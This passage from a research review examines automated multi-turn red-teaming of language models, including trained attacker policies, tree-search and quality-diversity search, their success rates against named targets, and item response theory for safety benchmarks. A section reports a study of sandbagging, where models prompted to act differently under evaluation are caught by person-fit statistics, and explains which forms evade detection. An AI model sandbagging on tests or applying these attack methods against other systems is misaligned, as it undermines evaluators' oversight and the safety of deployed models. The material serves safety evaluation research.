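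In the hierarchical method of Belaire and colleagues, the upper model receives the goal and writes a short guide for the next message. The lower model receives the guide and the history and writes the message. The upper model's reward includes the estimated value of the rest of the conversation. For the lower model, the program credits each token by how much the score drops when it blanks that token out. The program reuses the target's original reply for this, which saves queries but doesn't show how the target would have answered the altered message.

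Learning at both levels worked better than learning at only one. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 75.2% when both models learned, 47.0% when only the lower one did, and 40.7% when only the upper one did. The 75.2% comes from a test in which the target received only the latest message. When it received the whole conversation, the rate was 62.5%.

DialTree, the method in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, samples its training runs as a tree, so the tester can compare several messages sent from the same point. It prunes malformed and off-topic branches and thins out the rest at random. Because it doesn't rank branches by score, it can keep harmless preparatory messages that a score-ranked beam search would drop for scoring low.

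Training on trees instead of separate runs raised success by an average of 9.8 points across three targets. The trees probably also used fewer queries, because a five-turn tree with two branches per turn produces 32 conversations from 62 messages, while 32 separate conversations take 160. But when training was repeated with different random seeds, results on commercial targets had standard deviations of 3 to 11 points, so a single comparison showing a 9.8-point gain is only moderate evidence. Success rose as the runs grew from one turn to five, then dipped at seven. The researchers attribute the dip to giving only one reward, late in the run.

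Giving a whole run the same credit also caused a formatting problem in DialTree. Its tester has to mark which part of its output is private planning and which part is the message. Most runs scored badly early in training, and the updates penalized these marks along with everything else. The share of malformed outputs rose from almost none to over 70%. DialTree fixed this by leaving the marks out of the update whenever a run had a negative advantage.

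Horal and colleagues' steering policy is one of the seven strategies their bandit chose from. A small network reads the conversation so far and produces a vector that the program places in front of the tester's input. The tester, Llama 3.1 8B, never changes. The network learned from 20,000 stored five-turn conversations, using half to imitate the unsteered tester and half to improve on it. The best version was also trained with a penalty for aggressive messages, which was strongest on the first turn and zero on the last. Its gains were small, between 1.75 and 6.75 points on four targets, as were a steering policy's gains of between 1 and 6.25 points on goals it had not seen in training.

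*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns without training any weights. After a success, the agent writes down any new tactic and the kinds of goal it suits, and uses these notes on all later goals. After a failure, it writes advice on wording, which it uses only to retry the same goal. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the agent succeeded on 80 of 100 goals without notes, 83 with either kind alone and 87 with both. All versions had one retry, so the comparison is fair, but a difference of seven goals in 100 could easily be chance.

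### How many tests pay for the training

Suppose training takes *T* queries, and let *c* be the average number of messages per failure. Training pays for itself after

*T* / (*c* without training − *c* with training)

failures. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the alternative to training could be to keep sampling messages from the untrained model. The one-message tester sampled 32 messages per case in each pass through the data, with three passes on the first two tasks and one on the third. The actual query counts may be lower, because the researchers counted only distinct queries. The sum uses the average success rates above and assumes that all cases are equally hard.

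| Task | Training queries, at most | Messages per failure, untrained | Messages per failure, trained | Failures needed to break even | Cases in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking back a correct answer | 7,008 | 52 | 2.4 | 141 | 73 |
| Ignoring a preference | 1,920 | 13 | 6.9 | 314 | 20 |
| Harmful statements | 18,368 | 26 | 1.3 | 738 | 574 |

If one failure per case is enough, none of the three testers saves as much work on its own list of cases as its training took. If a tester worked equally well on every target, the savings would make up for the training after two targets on the first and third tasks and sixteen on the second.

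This comparison counts the queries used in training but ignores the failures found when training runs against the real target. For a fixed list of cases, a fairer comparison gives the untrained model the same number of queries. On the first task, that means 96 attempts per case, which would produce at least one failure in up to 84% of cases, compared with 42% for the trained tester's single attempt. On harmful statements, it means 32 attempts per case and failures in up to 71% of cases, compared with 77% for the trained tester's single attempt. Zhang and colleagues warn that a higher success rate can reflect more search instead of a better method, and here much of the search happened during training. A trained tester is most useful to someone who regularly has new goals to test.

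DialTree took far more training. With 500 goals, ten passes and four branches per turn, training could use up to 580,000 messages if the program discards some branches before querying the target, or 1.7 million if it does so afterwards. In the test, the trained tester needed about 3 messages per failure, compared with about 150 for the beam search of Mehrotra and colleagues. It would have to find 3,900 to 11,300 failures for its total message count, including training, to match the beam search's. It found about 1,960 in its test on 12 targets.

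But all the training messages went to Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run cheaply on one's own computers. Someone who pays only for messages to a large commercial target therefore saves money with DialTree from the first goal. Whether training is worthwhile then depends less on the number of queries than on whether the tester's skill transfers to that target.

The steering policy is much harder to justify by this measure. Its stored conversations contain 100,000 messages, and it saves only about 0.6 messages per failure, so it would have to find roughly 173,000 failures to break even. Chen and colleagues' notes require no separate training queries, because the agent writes them during the test.

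### When the target changes

DialTree transferred well to other models. After training against the 1B model alone, it succeeded on 53.5% to 90% of goals on 12 others. On Claude 4 Sonnet it reached 71%, compared with 1.5% for the same tester before reinforcement learning. The hierarchical tester of Belaire and colleagues also transferred to a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, but less well, succeeding on 41% of goals when the target received the full history.

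Transfer can also fail. When Huang and colleagues tried three of their testers on one another's targets, the better a tester had done on its own target, the worse it transferred. Three testers are too few to establish a rule, but a tester that exploits a peculiarity of one model would do well on that model and poorly on others.

He and colleagues found that runs against Qwen2.5 7B could recover from an early refusal, while runs against gpt-oss-20b rarely did. A tester trained on the Qwen model may therefore learn to take risks in its opening messages that ruin its chances against gpt-oss-20b.

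Training on several targets may help, but the order seems to matter. When Horal and colleagues trained their steering policy on a mix of conversations with Llama and Claude 3 Haiku, the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 37.75% to 43%. When they trained it on the Llama conversations first and then the Claude ones, the success rate fell to 36.25%.

More training goals don't guarantee a better tester either. In a smaller version of DialTree, raising the number of goals from 200 to 500 lowered its success rate against GPT-4o from 77.5% to 51%.

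A tester that has settled on one pattern works much like a static test, and a developer can update the target to resist that pattern without fixing related weaknesses. The tester then needs retraining, and it has to be useful enough before the next update to justify the effort. Continuing from its current weights may not work, because if the old pattern no longer produces any failures, a reward of 0 or 1 gives the tester nothing to learn from. A graded reward can let it learn again. The developer can also go back to an earlier, more varied version of the tester, or keep several testers with different patterns.

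## Computerized adaptive testing: choosing the most informative item

If a developer updates the target and then retrains the tester, a lower success rate could mean the target is safer or the new tester is worse. Schools face a similar problem when pupils sit different exam papers. *Item response theory* (IRT) deals with it by placing pupils and questions on one scale, and *computerized adaptive testing* uses that scale to pick each pupil's next question. In 2026, two groups of researchers tried both methods on safety tests for language models.

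### Ability, difficulty and information

An *item* is a prepared question whose statistical properties the tester already knows from the answers of earlier test-takers. In a safety test it is usually one message, and the target passes if it responds as the test requires, for instance by refusing a dangerous request. Both groups used the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability of a pass is

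*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the target's *ability*, a term from educational testing that in a safety test means a general tendency to pass. The item's *difficulty*, *b*, is the ability at which a target passes half the time. Its *discrimination*, *a*, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. With a discrimination of 2, a target one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time and a target one unit below it passes 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much less useful for telling the two targets apart.

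Researchers find *a* and *b* by *calibration*, which means giving all the items to many models and choosing the values that best fit the recorded passes and failures. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so they usually set ability to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

*Fisher information* measures how precisely an answer pins down θ, and the information from separate items adds up:

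information = *a*² · *P* · (1 − *P*)

standard error of θ = 1 / √(total information)

With a discrimination of 2, an item that the target passes half the time carries 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 unit of information. An item that it passes 95% of the time carries only 0.19, because the tester could have guessed the result. Ten items of the first kind give a standard error of about 0.32, and it would take 53 of the easier items to reach the same precision.

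An adaptive test starts from a guess, usually θ = 0, and picks the item that gives the most information at that value. After each answer it re-estimates θ and picks again. Suppose all items have a discrimination of 2, the prior for θ is standard normal, and the first item has a difficulty of 0. If the target passes, the most probable value of θ rises to 0.52, so the next item should have a difficulty near 0.52. If the target then fails that item, the estimate falls to 0.17.

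The test can stop once the standard error is small enough. ATLAS, the method in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), uses this rule, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, a common-sense reasoning test with 5,600 items, 41 items were enough to estimate a model's ability to within 0.16 on average. To rank several models, *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) stops testing once the order of each neighbouring pair is clear, so it uses few items on models that are far apart in ability.

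With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% interval still extends about 0.62 either side of the estimate, so the target's true pass rate on an item it seems to pass half the time could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. A small standard error also doesn't limit the probability of a wrong verdict. Limiting that probability requires a different kind of stopping rule.

### Locating a model and finding its weaknesses

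Adaptive testing and adaptive red teaming both use the last answer to choose the next question. But an adaptive test selects items that the target passes about half the time, while a red teamer looks for messages that will probably make it fail. *CART*, for example, is a red-teaming loop that starts broadly and then follows weaknesses as they appear (*CART* (2026)). The table shows how much choosing questions for one goal sacrifices the other, with a discrimination of 2 throughout.

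| Chance that the target fails each item | Expected failures in ten items | Standard error after ten items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.73 |

A red teamer who uses items the target fails 95% of the time gets nearly twice as many failures as the adaptive test, but learns no more about θ than from items the target almost always passes.

If all items discriminate equally well, the most informative item is also the one most likely to make the target fail, unless the target fails some items more than half the time. A well-protected model usually passes every item more than half the time, so an adaptive test of it will look a lot like a search for failures. But the test can only use items already in its bank, so it estimates how the target compares with other models on known weaknesses and won't discover new ones.

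The share of items failed in an adaptive test means little by itself, because the test steers every target towards a share near 50%. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses the estimated ability to predict the chance of a pass on every item that was not asked, then averages these predictions with the observed answers. This average estimates the score on the whole item bank, but not propensity, because the items were not sampled from ordinary conversations.

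### How much adaptive selection saves

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on recorded answers to six safety benchmarks. They calibrated the items on some models, held out ten others, and checked whether a small selection of items ranked those ten in the same order as the full benchmark. The table gives the number of items at which the adaptive test first reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation achieved by the same number of randomly chosen items.

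| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 (not reached) | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The headline reduction is 99.9%, for AIR-Bench, where six items replaced 5,694. But 38 random items from the same benchmark reached 0.93, a reduction of 99.3% without any calibration. Most of the reduction comes from the benchmark's redundancy. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that only a few AIR-Bench items discriminate sharply, so the adaptive test soon runs out of them, while a larger random sample includes some by chance.

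On HarmBench, choosing items at random worked as well as choosing them adaptively. On SafetyBench, random choice did much better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items, except on very short tests, where adaptive choice was ahead (0.71 against 0.46 with 19 items). The calibration may explain why adaptive choice did worse on SafetyBench. Only 29 models had taken the benchmark and ten were held out, so the researchers had to estimate two numbers for each of 11,435 items from the answers of 19 models.

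They also value IRT for separating models that all score close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This wide range in ability corresponds to a narrow range in scores, from roughly 0.957 to 0.999. In 1,000 items, that is the difference between 43 failures and one, so the estimate at the top of the range rests on almost no failures.

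The larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), covers 192 models and eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. It measures how well a short test predicts the full score of models left out of the calibration. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive items predicted the score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and cost 97–99% less to run than the full benchmark. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. With 50, random choice matched or beat adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks.

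The two studies disagree about HarmBench. They used different judges and measures of success, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more than twice as many models and took more care over calibration. When they split the models in two and calibrated each half separately, the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Like the top scores in a tree search, the highest discriminations tend to be overestimates. An adaptive test favours those items, which makes its standard error too small. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised the share of discrimination kept from 28% to 68%.

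### What the benchmarks measure

An average over safety benchmarks makes sense only if the benchmarks measure something in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked for a few underlying factors that would account for the differences among the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

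The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness runs from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where refusing counts as a pass, to OR-Bench-Hard, where the requests only look harmful and refusing counts as a failure. Models that did well on the first two tests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. The evidence for a third factor is weaker than the evidence for at least two, since some of the statistical criteria support only two.

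In a simple average of all eight benchmarks, the scores therefore partly cancel out. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, 25 random items recovered the models' overall ranking with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.65, a bigger improvement than any item-selection method gave. The reversed average is easier to estimate, but it rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so few developers would want to maximise it.

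### Detecting answers that don't fit

IRT can also flag a target whose pattern of passes and failures is unlikely for its estimated ability. Suppose a target has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy items, 50% on a medium one and 10% on each of two hard ones. It could pass three of the five items in several ways. The probability of passing the easy and medium items and failing the hard ones is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33%. The probability of failing the easy ones and passing the other three is 0.1⁴ × 0.5, or 0.005%. *Person-fit* statistics compare the probability of the observed pattern with what is normal at that ability, and examiners use them to catch cheating and careless answers.

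Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. Their system prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied to every item, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the alarm so that it would also flag 10% of ordinary models.

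The statistic detected 80% to 100% of selective sandbagging, depending on the wording of the prompt, but only 35% of cases where the model sandbagged on every item. A model that is extra cautious on every item gives the same pattern of answers as a safer model. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate detected 84% of those cases, but the earlier estimate must come from a time when the model wasn't sandbagging.

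These rates come from about 30 runs of each type, and the models were following an instruction. A model that had learned to hide might spread its changes more carefully, and one that recognised every item as a test would look like the uniformly cautious models. If 10 models in 1,000 sandbagged selectively, an auditor who caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest models would flag nine sandbagging models and 99 honest ones.

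A short adaptive test can't also serve as this check. The statistic relies on some answers being surprising, but items in an adaptive test are chosen because their answers are hard to predict. If the chance of a pass is 50% on every item, all patterns of answers are equally probable, so none can look suspicious. The researchers used 196 items for the check, and a smaller version with 100 items worked about as well.

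### Four assumptions and a conversation

Everything so far concerns single messages. The mathematics needs four assumptions, and conversations put a strain on all of them.

**A calibrated item bank.** The tester needs *a* and *b* for every item, but when it improvises a message, it has no other models' answers from which to estimate them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict the difficulty of new coding tasks from their text, tests and solutions, and their predictions are better than those based on each agent's average success rate. *SecProbe* (2026) describes a system that writes new security tasks when its bank has none that is informative enough, tries them on a pool of coding agents and refits the model. Either approach could extend a bank of safety items, but the second requires running every new item on many models. Calibration also goes out of date,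 because developers can train their models on the items in a public bank.

Adaptive testing assumes that answers are independent: for a given ability, the answer to one item doesn't affect the chance of passing another. That is reasonable if every item starts a fresh conversation, but not within a single conversation. If any two of ten answers have a correlation of 0.3 that ability doesn't explain, the ten carry about as much information as 2.7 independent answers. The standard error is then about 0.61, but the formula that assumes independence gives 0.32, so the test would stop far too early.

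A message's difficulty also depends on what came before it, as in the earlier four-message example, so a question asked directly and the same question asked after preparatory messages would have to be separate items in IRT. A bank of 100 messages allows about nine billion five-message sequences, far too many to calibrate.

**Few dimensions.** A single ability is already too simple for single-message tests, as the three factors show, and conversations may involve more abilities, such as resistance to gradual pressure. This assumption is the easiest to relax, because θ can be a list of numbers instead of one. She and Lin tried this on a data-analysis agent at Meta, using a benchmark of 519 questions. With 100 questions, an adaptive test with one ability estimated the pass rate on the full benchmark with an error of 2.92 percentage points, hardly better than the 2.94 from choosing questions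 at random. With several abilities, the error fell to 1.97 points.

Adding dimensions doesn't help if a trait can be too strong as well as too weak. In the two-parameter model, a higher θ always means a better chance of passing. But when a user contradicts the target, it should give way if it is wrong and hold firm if it is right, so neither the most nor the least stubborn target does best. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes this objection to using ordinary IRT for behavioural tendencies and proposes a model with a rising and a falling curve, in which the target passes only if its tendency lies within a certain range. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides item banks for that model.

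Adaptive testing assumes that a pupil's ability stays the same during the exam. In a multi-turn test, the preparatory messages are meant to change how readily the target fails. To detect such a change, we need the risk of failure at each turn among the conversations that have had no failure so far. The share of conversations still free of failures isn't enough, because it falls even when the risk is constant. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), that share often dropped below half within ten turns for untrained models, but a constant 7% risk per turn would also reduce it to 48%. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) models the risk at each turn directly, for targets that face up to eight challenges to a correct answer, and lets it depend on the dialogue up to that point. Such a model assumes neither independence nor stability, but it doesn't choose the next message.

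### Treating a whole run as one item

The obvious fix is to treat a whole run as one item, as bandit methods do. Each item is a scripted conversation with one result, and the adaptive test chooses the next script instead of the next message. This restores independence between items and a stable ability. If each script has five messages, a discrimination of 2 and a 50% chance of failure, ten scripts would give a standard error of 0.32 and use 50 messages.

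A fixed script can go wrong when the target says something the script's writer didn't expect. A test can instead fix only the scenario and let a program act as the tester and write the messages, but then a better tester makes every item harder. Ge and colleagues met a similar problem with coding agents, which consist of a language model and the software around it. They gave each part its own ability and added the two, which let them predict results for new combinations of known parts. A model of red teaming could include a similar term for the tester's skill. The target's replies are also random, so one run is a noisy measure of an item. *CWE-bench* (2026) deals with this in a security test by running every task four times and fitting the number of passes.

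Reducing five exchanges to a pass or a failure wastes much of what the judge saw. The *graded response model* keeps more of it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the formula, in which every grade *k* has its own threshold *b*ₖ:

*P*(grade *k* or better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ)))

With only two grades, the graded model reduces to the two-parameter model. Suppose a judge sorts runs into clean, minor lapse, serious lapse and complete failure, with thresholds at 1, 0 and −1 and a discrimination of 2, and that 95% of a target's runs are clean or show only a minor lapse. If those runs count as passes and the rest as failures, each run carries 0.19 units of information. With all four grades it carries 0.82, because the 95% is now split into 72% clean runs and 23% minor lapses. Grades are therefore most valuable for targets that rarely fail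 outright, assuming that minor lapses reflect the same ability as serious ones.

Balkır and colleagues extended adaptive testing to continuous scores, including those from a judge model. On five tasks such as summarising and translating, their method ranked models using 2% of the items. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with the full results, 0.13 higher than rankings from the same number of random items. The 2% excludes calibration, and they estimate that the method saves more work than calibration takes after about 70 model evaluations. Each task involves a single output from the model.

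Nobody appears to have published a test of this repair on multi-turn safety conversations. Spagliardi and colleagues used one-shot prompts and left graded scores and agents for future work. *TestAgent* (2025) describes adaptive testing through conversation, but it uses a language model to test people.

The closest evidence comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which included TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service conversations. Each conversation counted as one item, scored pass or fail. Ndzomga kept only the conversations that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, which roughly halved the test. The shorter test's rankings of agents had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full results, compared with 0.86 for random selections of the same size. This suggests that whole conversations can work as items and that those with intermediate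 pass rates are the most informative. But every agent received the same selection, and the test measured competence rather than safety.

Results are mixed for agents that carry out long tasks without a user. She and Lin found that adaptive testing with several abilities gave the most accurate scores, yet they deployed fixed sets of questions, spread across the range of difficulty, because these were simpler to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares ways of choosing 32 tasks for agents that operate a computer. A method based on IRT had an average error of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for random tasks spread across difficulty levels, though the IRT method had only eight agents to calibrate on. According to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), choosing coding tasks purely for their information tends to yield tasks that are too hard and too similar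 to one another. Its remedy is to divide the tasks by difficulty and then pick the most informative ones within each level.

A first experiment on safety conversations would be fairly small. Running 200 five-message scripts once on each of 100 models takes 100,000 messages, as many as Horal and colleagues used to train their steering policy. Researchers could calibrate the scripts on 75 of the models, then test on the other 25 whether ten adaptively chosen runs predict a model's results on all 200 scripts better than ten runs spread at random across difficulty levels.

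## Coverage: how much of the space of failures a search has reached

Since an item bank holds only known weaknesses, a tester who wants to map failures also needs to know how much of the map is still blank. Coverage expresses this as a fraction:

coverage = categories reached / categories in the space

The categories can be failure types, strategies, topics or features of the conversation, such as the number of turns or the target's system prompt. A test that covers one kind of category well can cover another badly.

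### One bank, two kinds of coverage

*MultiBreak*, a bank published in May 2026, contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. They pursue 2,665 harmful goals in 26 topics. The researchers measure how evenly the conversations are spread over the topics with *normalised entropy*:

*D* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *K*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of conversations in category *i*, and *K* is the number of categories. *D* is 1 if all categories have equal shares and 0 if one category contains all the conversations. The bank scores 0.94 on topics, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 for four earlier collections.

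The researchers also sorted the conversations into seven classes of strategy. Two of these, gradual escalation and role-play, account for 91% of the bank, and the same formula gives 0.51 for the strategies. They are less varied than three equally common strategies would be, while the topics are about as varied as 21 equally common topics. Plain coverage is 100% for both topics and strategies, because each one appears at least once.

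People also concentrate on a few strategies. In a red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed, one of seven strategy families made up 51% of the dialogues, although a different family had the highest success rate. *ASPIRE* (2026), a tester for AI agents, therefore scores entropy separately for an attack's consequences, its method, and where it entered the system.

### What the longer conversations found

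*MultiBreak* covers conversation lengths from two to six turns more evenly than earlier collections do. None of its conversations is longer than six turns, while the human testers' conversations in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* have up to 34.

The bank's conversations succeeded more often than single messages with the same goals, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the topics where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. But this comparison favours the conversations, because each one entered the bank only after it had succeeded against several models.

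A smaller experiment avoids that problem by having the trained generators write conversations for 50 new goals without this selection. Averaged over three targets, the original single requests succeeded 10% of the time, conversations of two to six turns 17.5%, and conversations of seven to ten turns 16.5%. Going beyond six turns didn't raise the success rate, perhaps because the generators had trained mainly on shorter examples.

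Keeping only successful conversations also shifted the mix of topics toward those that models already fail on. Risky medical, legal, financial and technical advice grew from 8% of the original goals to 25% of the bank, while fraud shrank from 20% to 9%.

Some of those failures may also be the judge's mistakes. People checked a sample and found that one judge, Llama Guard, had marked 60% of harmless replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as harmful. The bank's success rate against the DeepSeek model was 83% with Llama Guard as the judge and 27% with GPT-4o-mini.

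### Who defines the whole

A coverage percentage depends on who listed the categories and how finely they divided them. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts six threat categories, so finding one failure in each gives 100% coverage. GPT-5 created *MultiBreak*'s 26 topics by grouping the labels of existing datasets, so missing a danger that none of those datasets included doesn't lower the score.

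Researchers measure variety in three main ways:

- *Cells filled in a grid.* The tester chooses two or more features, divides each into categories and counts the combinations reached. This gives a percentage, but only of the chosen grid.
- *Distinct clusters.* A program groups similar failures and counts the groups. The count depends on how similar two failures must be to share a group. With the threshold that *MultiBreak* uses, the 1,400 goals of an earlier collection shrink to 656.
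- *Embedding distance.* A model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the program averages the distances between them. Two texts can be far apart and still exploit the same weakness.

Measures based on clusters or distances don't need a list of failure categories in advance, but without one they can't show what share of the possible failures a test has found.

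The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) discounts near-duplicates instead. It scores the similarity of two successful attacks by the share of building blocks they have in common, ignoring blocks that all attacks use. For *k* equally weighted successes, the effective number of distinct attacks is *k*² divided by the sum of similarities over all ordered pairs, including each attack's similarity of 1 with itself. Ten successes with a similarity of 0.5 between every two count as 100 / (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8 distinct attacks.

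### Quality-diversity search, step by step

Most searches described so far try to raise a score. *Quality-diversity search* tries to fill a grid with the best example it can find for each cell. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought the method to red teaming. Their grid had ten risk categories and ten styles of prompt, which makes 100 cells, and each cell stored one single-message prompt. Once the grid has some starting prompts, the program repeats five steps:

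1. It picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first changing the risk category and then the style.
3. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original prompt.
4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
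5. The prompt with the less safe answer keeps the cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 of the 100 stored prompts elicited unsafe replies from Llama 2-chat 7B. Adapting old prompts to new cells seems to help. When Samvelyan and colleagues used the method to find trivia questions that a model gets wrong, it filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the program wrote each question from scratch.

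A full grid can still contain little variety. Without the third step, 99% of the prompts succeeded, but their overlap in wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. The program also files each prompt under the cell it was meant for, without checking that it belongs there. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies this kind of search to AI agents, also cautions that grid coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity.

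Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, compared quality-diversity search with other methods, again using single messages, with 15,000 queries per method. They sorted requests into 625 cells by how indirect the request is and how much authority the user claims. The table shows how many cells each method reached and, in brackets, how many contained a failure, meaning a harm score above 0.5.

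| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | 394 (370) | 227 (146) | 452 (0) |
| Repeated refinement of a prompt | 384 (291) | 395 (73) | 366 (0) |
| Tree of Attacks | 261 (255) | 160 (68) | 188 (0) |

Random prompts reached fewer than 10% of the cells on every target. On GPT-OSS-20B, repeated refinement reached far more cells than quality-diversity search but found failures in half as many cells as that search did. Coverage of situations therefore has to be reported separately from coverage of failures.

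A common combined measure, the *QD-score*, hides this difference. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), which trains testers to fill a grid, defines it as the sum of the harm scores in all filled cells. In the experiment by Munshi and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini never failed but had a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B (213 versus 166), because its many moderate scores added up to a larger total.

The grid doesn't record what kind of harm occurred, so the failures in 370 cells on Llama-3-8B could all be the same harm, requested in 370 ways. The choice of 625 cells is also arbitrary, and it affects the coverage figure. With 394 of the 625 cells filled, coverage is 63%, but if we merged the cells into 25 larger ones, it would be between 64% and 100%.

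Coverage also varies between runs. With 3,000 queries per run, it averaged 24% on Llama 4 Maverick with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the difference between 394 and 384 cells in the table means little.

### From prompts to conversation plans

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) extended quality-diversity search to multi-turn conversations. Its archive stores plans instead of prompts. A plan is a series of phases, each with an aim and a turn limit, and a language model improvises the messages. The search creates new plans by revising an old one, combining two, or generating one from scratch.

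The archive has one cell for each of six risk categories, and each cell holds up to 15 plans. Admission depends on a combination of how far a plan's description lies from those of its nearest neighbours in the cell and how the plan ranks among those neighbours on success rate and worst harm. A plan that closely resembles a stronger one therefore tends to be dropped, while an unusual plan can stay with a lower success rate. This avoids a fixed list of styles. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) also removes the grid and groups prompts by similarity alone.

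The search in *EvoFlint* runs for five generations, with 15 candidates per cell and three trials per candidate, and uses about 1,350 conversations of up to ten turns. In its map for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the plans succeeded on 91% of cybercrime goals, 9% of goals involving other illegal activity and none of the chemical and biological ones. A developer could not tell from the overall success rate of 35.8% where to start.

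The map is less informative about variety within a category. The archive for GPT-4o contains 39 plans, but Qiao and colleagues give no measure of how different they are. The search also compares plans by their descriptions, and two plans with different descriptions may lead to much the same conversation.

### Estimating what remains unseen

A tester can estimate how much is missing without listing every possible failure type. The method is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If *n* runs have revealed *f*₁ failure types exactly once each, then

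chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Suppose 200 runs yield 12 failure types, six of them seen once. The estimate is 6 / 200, or 3%.

To see why this works, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a run shows type *i*, and assume that each run shows at most one type. The next run shows a new type if that type was absent from all *n* earlier runs:

expected chance of a new type = Σ *p*ᵢ · (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

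expected value of *f*₁ / *n* = Σ *p*ᵢ · (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums are almost equal. A type seen only once was nearly missed, so the number of such types indicates the total probability of the types the test missed.

The 3% is a share of all runs. If only 40 of the 200 runs were failures, the chance that the next *failure* is of a new type is about 6 / 40, or 15%. Neither figure measures how many types the search has not found or how serious they are.

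With 200 runs, the estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds whatever the probabilities are:

error ≤ 1 / *n* + 2.42 · √(ln(4 / γ) / *n*), with probability at least 1 − γ

For 200 runs and 95% confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points. It covers the worst case, so the real error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing an error below three points this way would take about 28,500 runs.

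Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same ratio for deciding when to release software. The ratio is an upper bound only on average, although they call it a conservative one. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, so a developer could not rely on it as a safe limit.

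### When the tester changes how it samples

The derivation assumes that every run is an independent draw from the same source. An adaptive tester breaks this assumption, and the resulting error can go in either direction.

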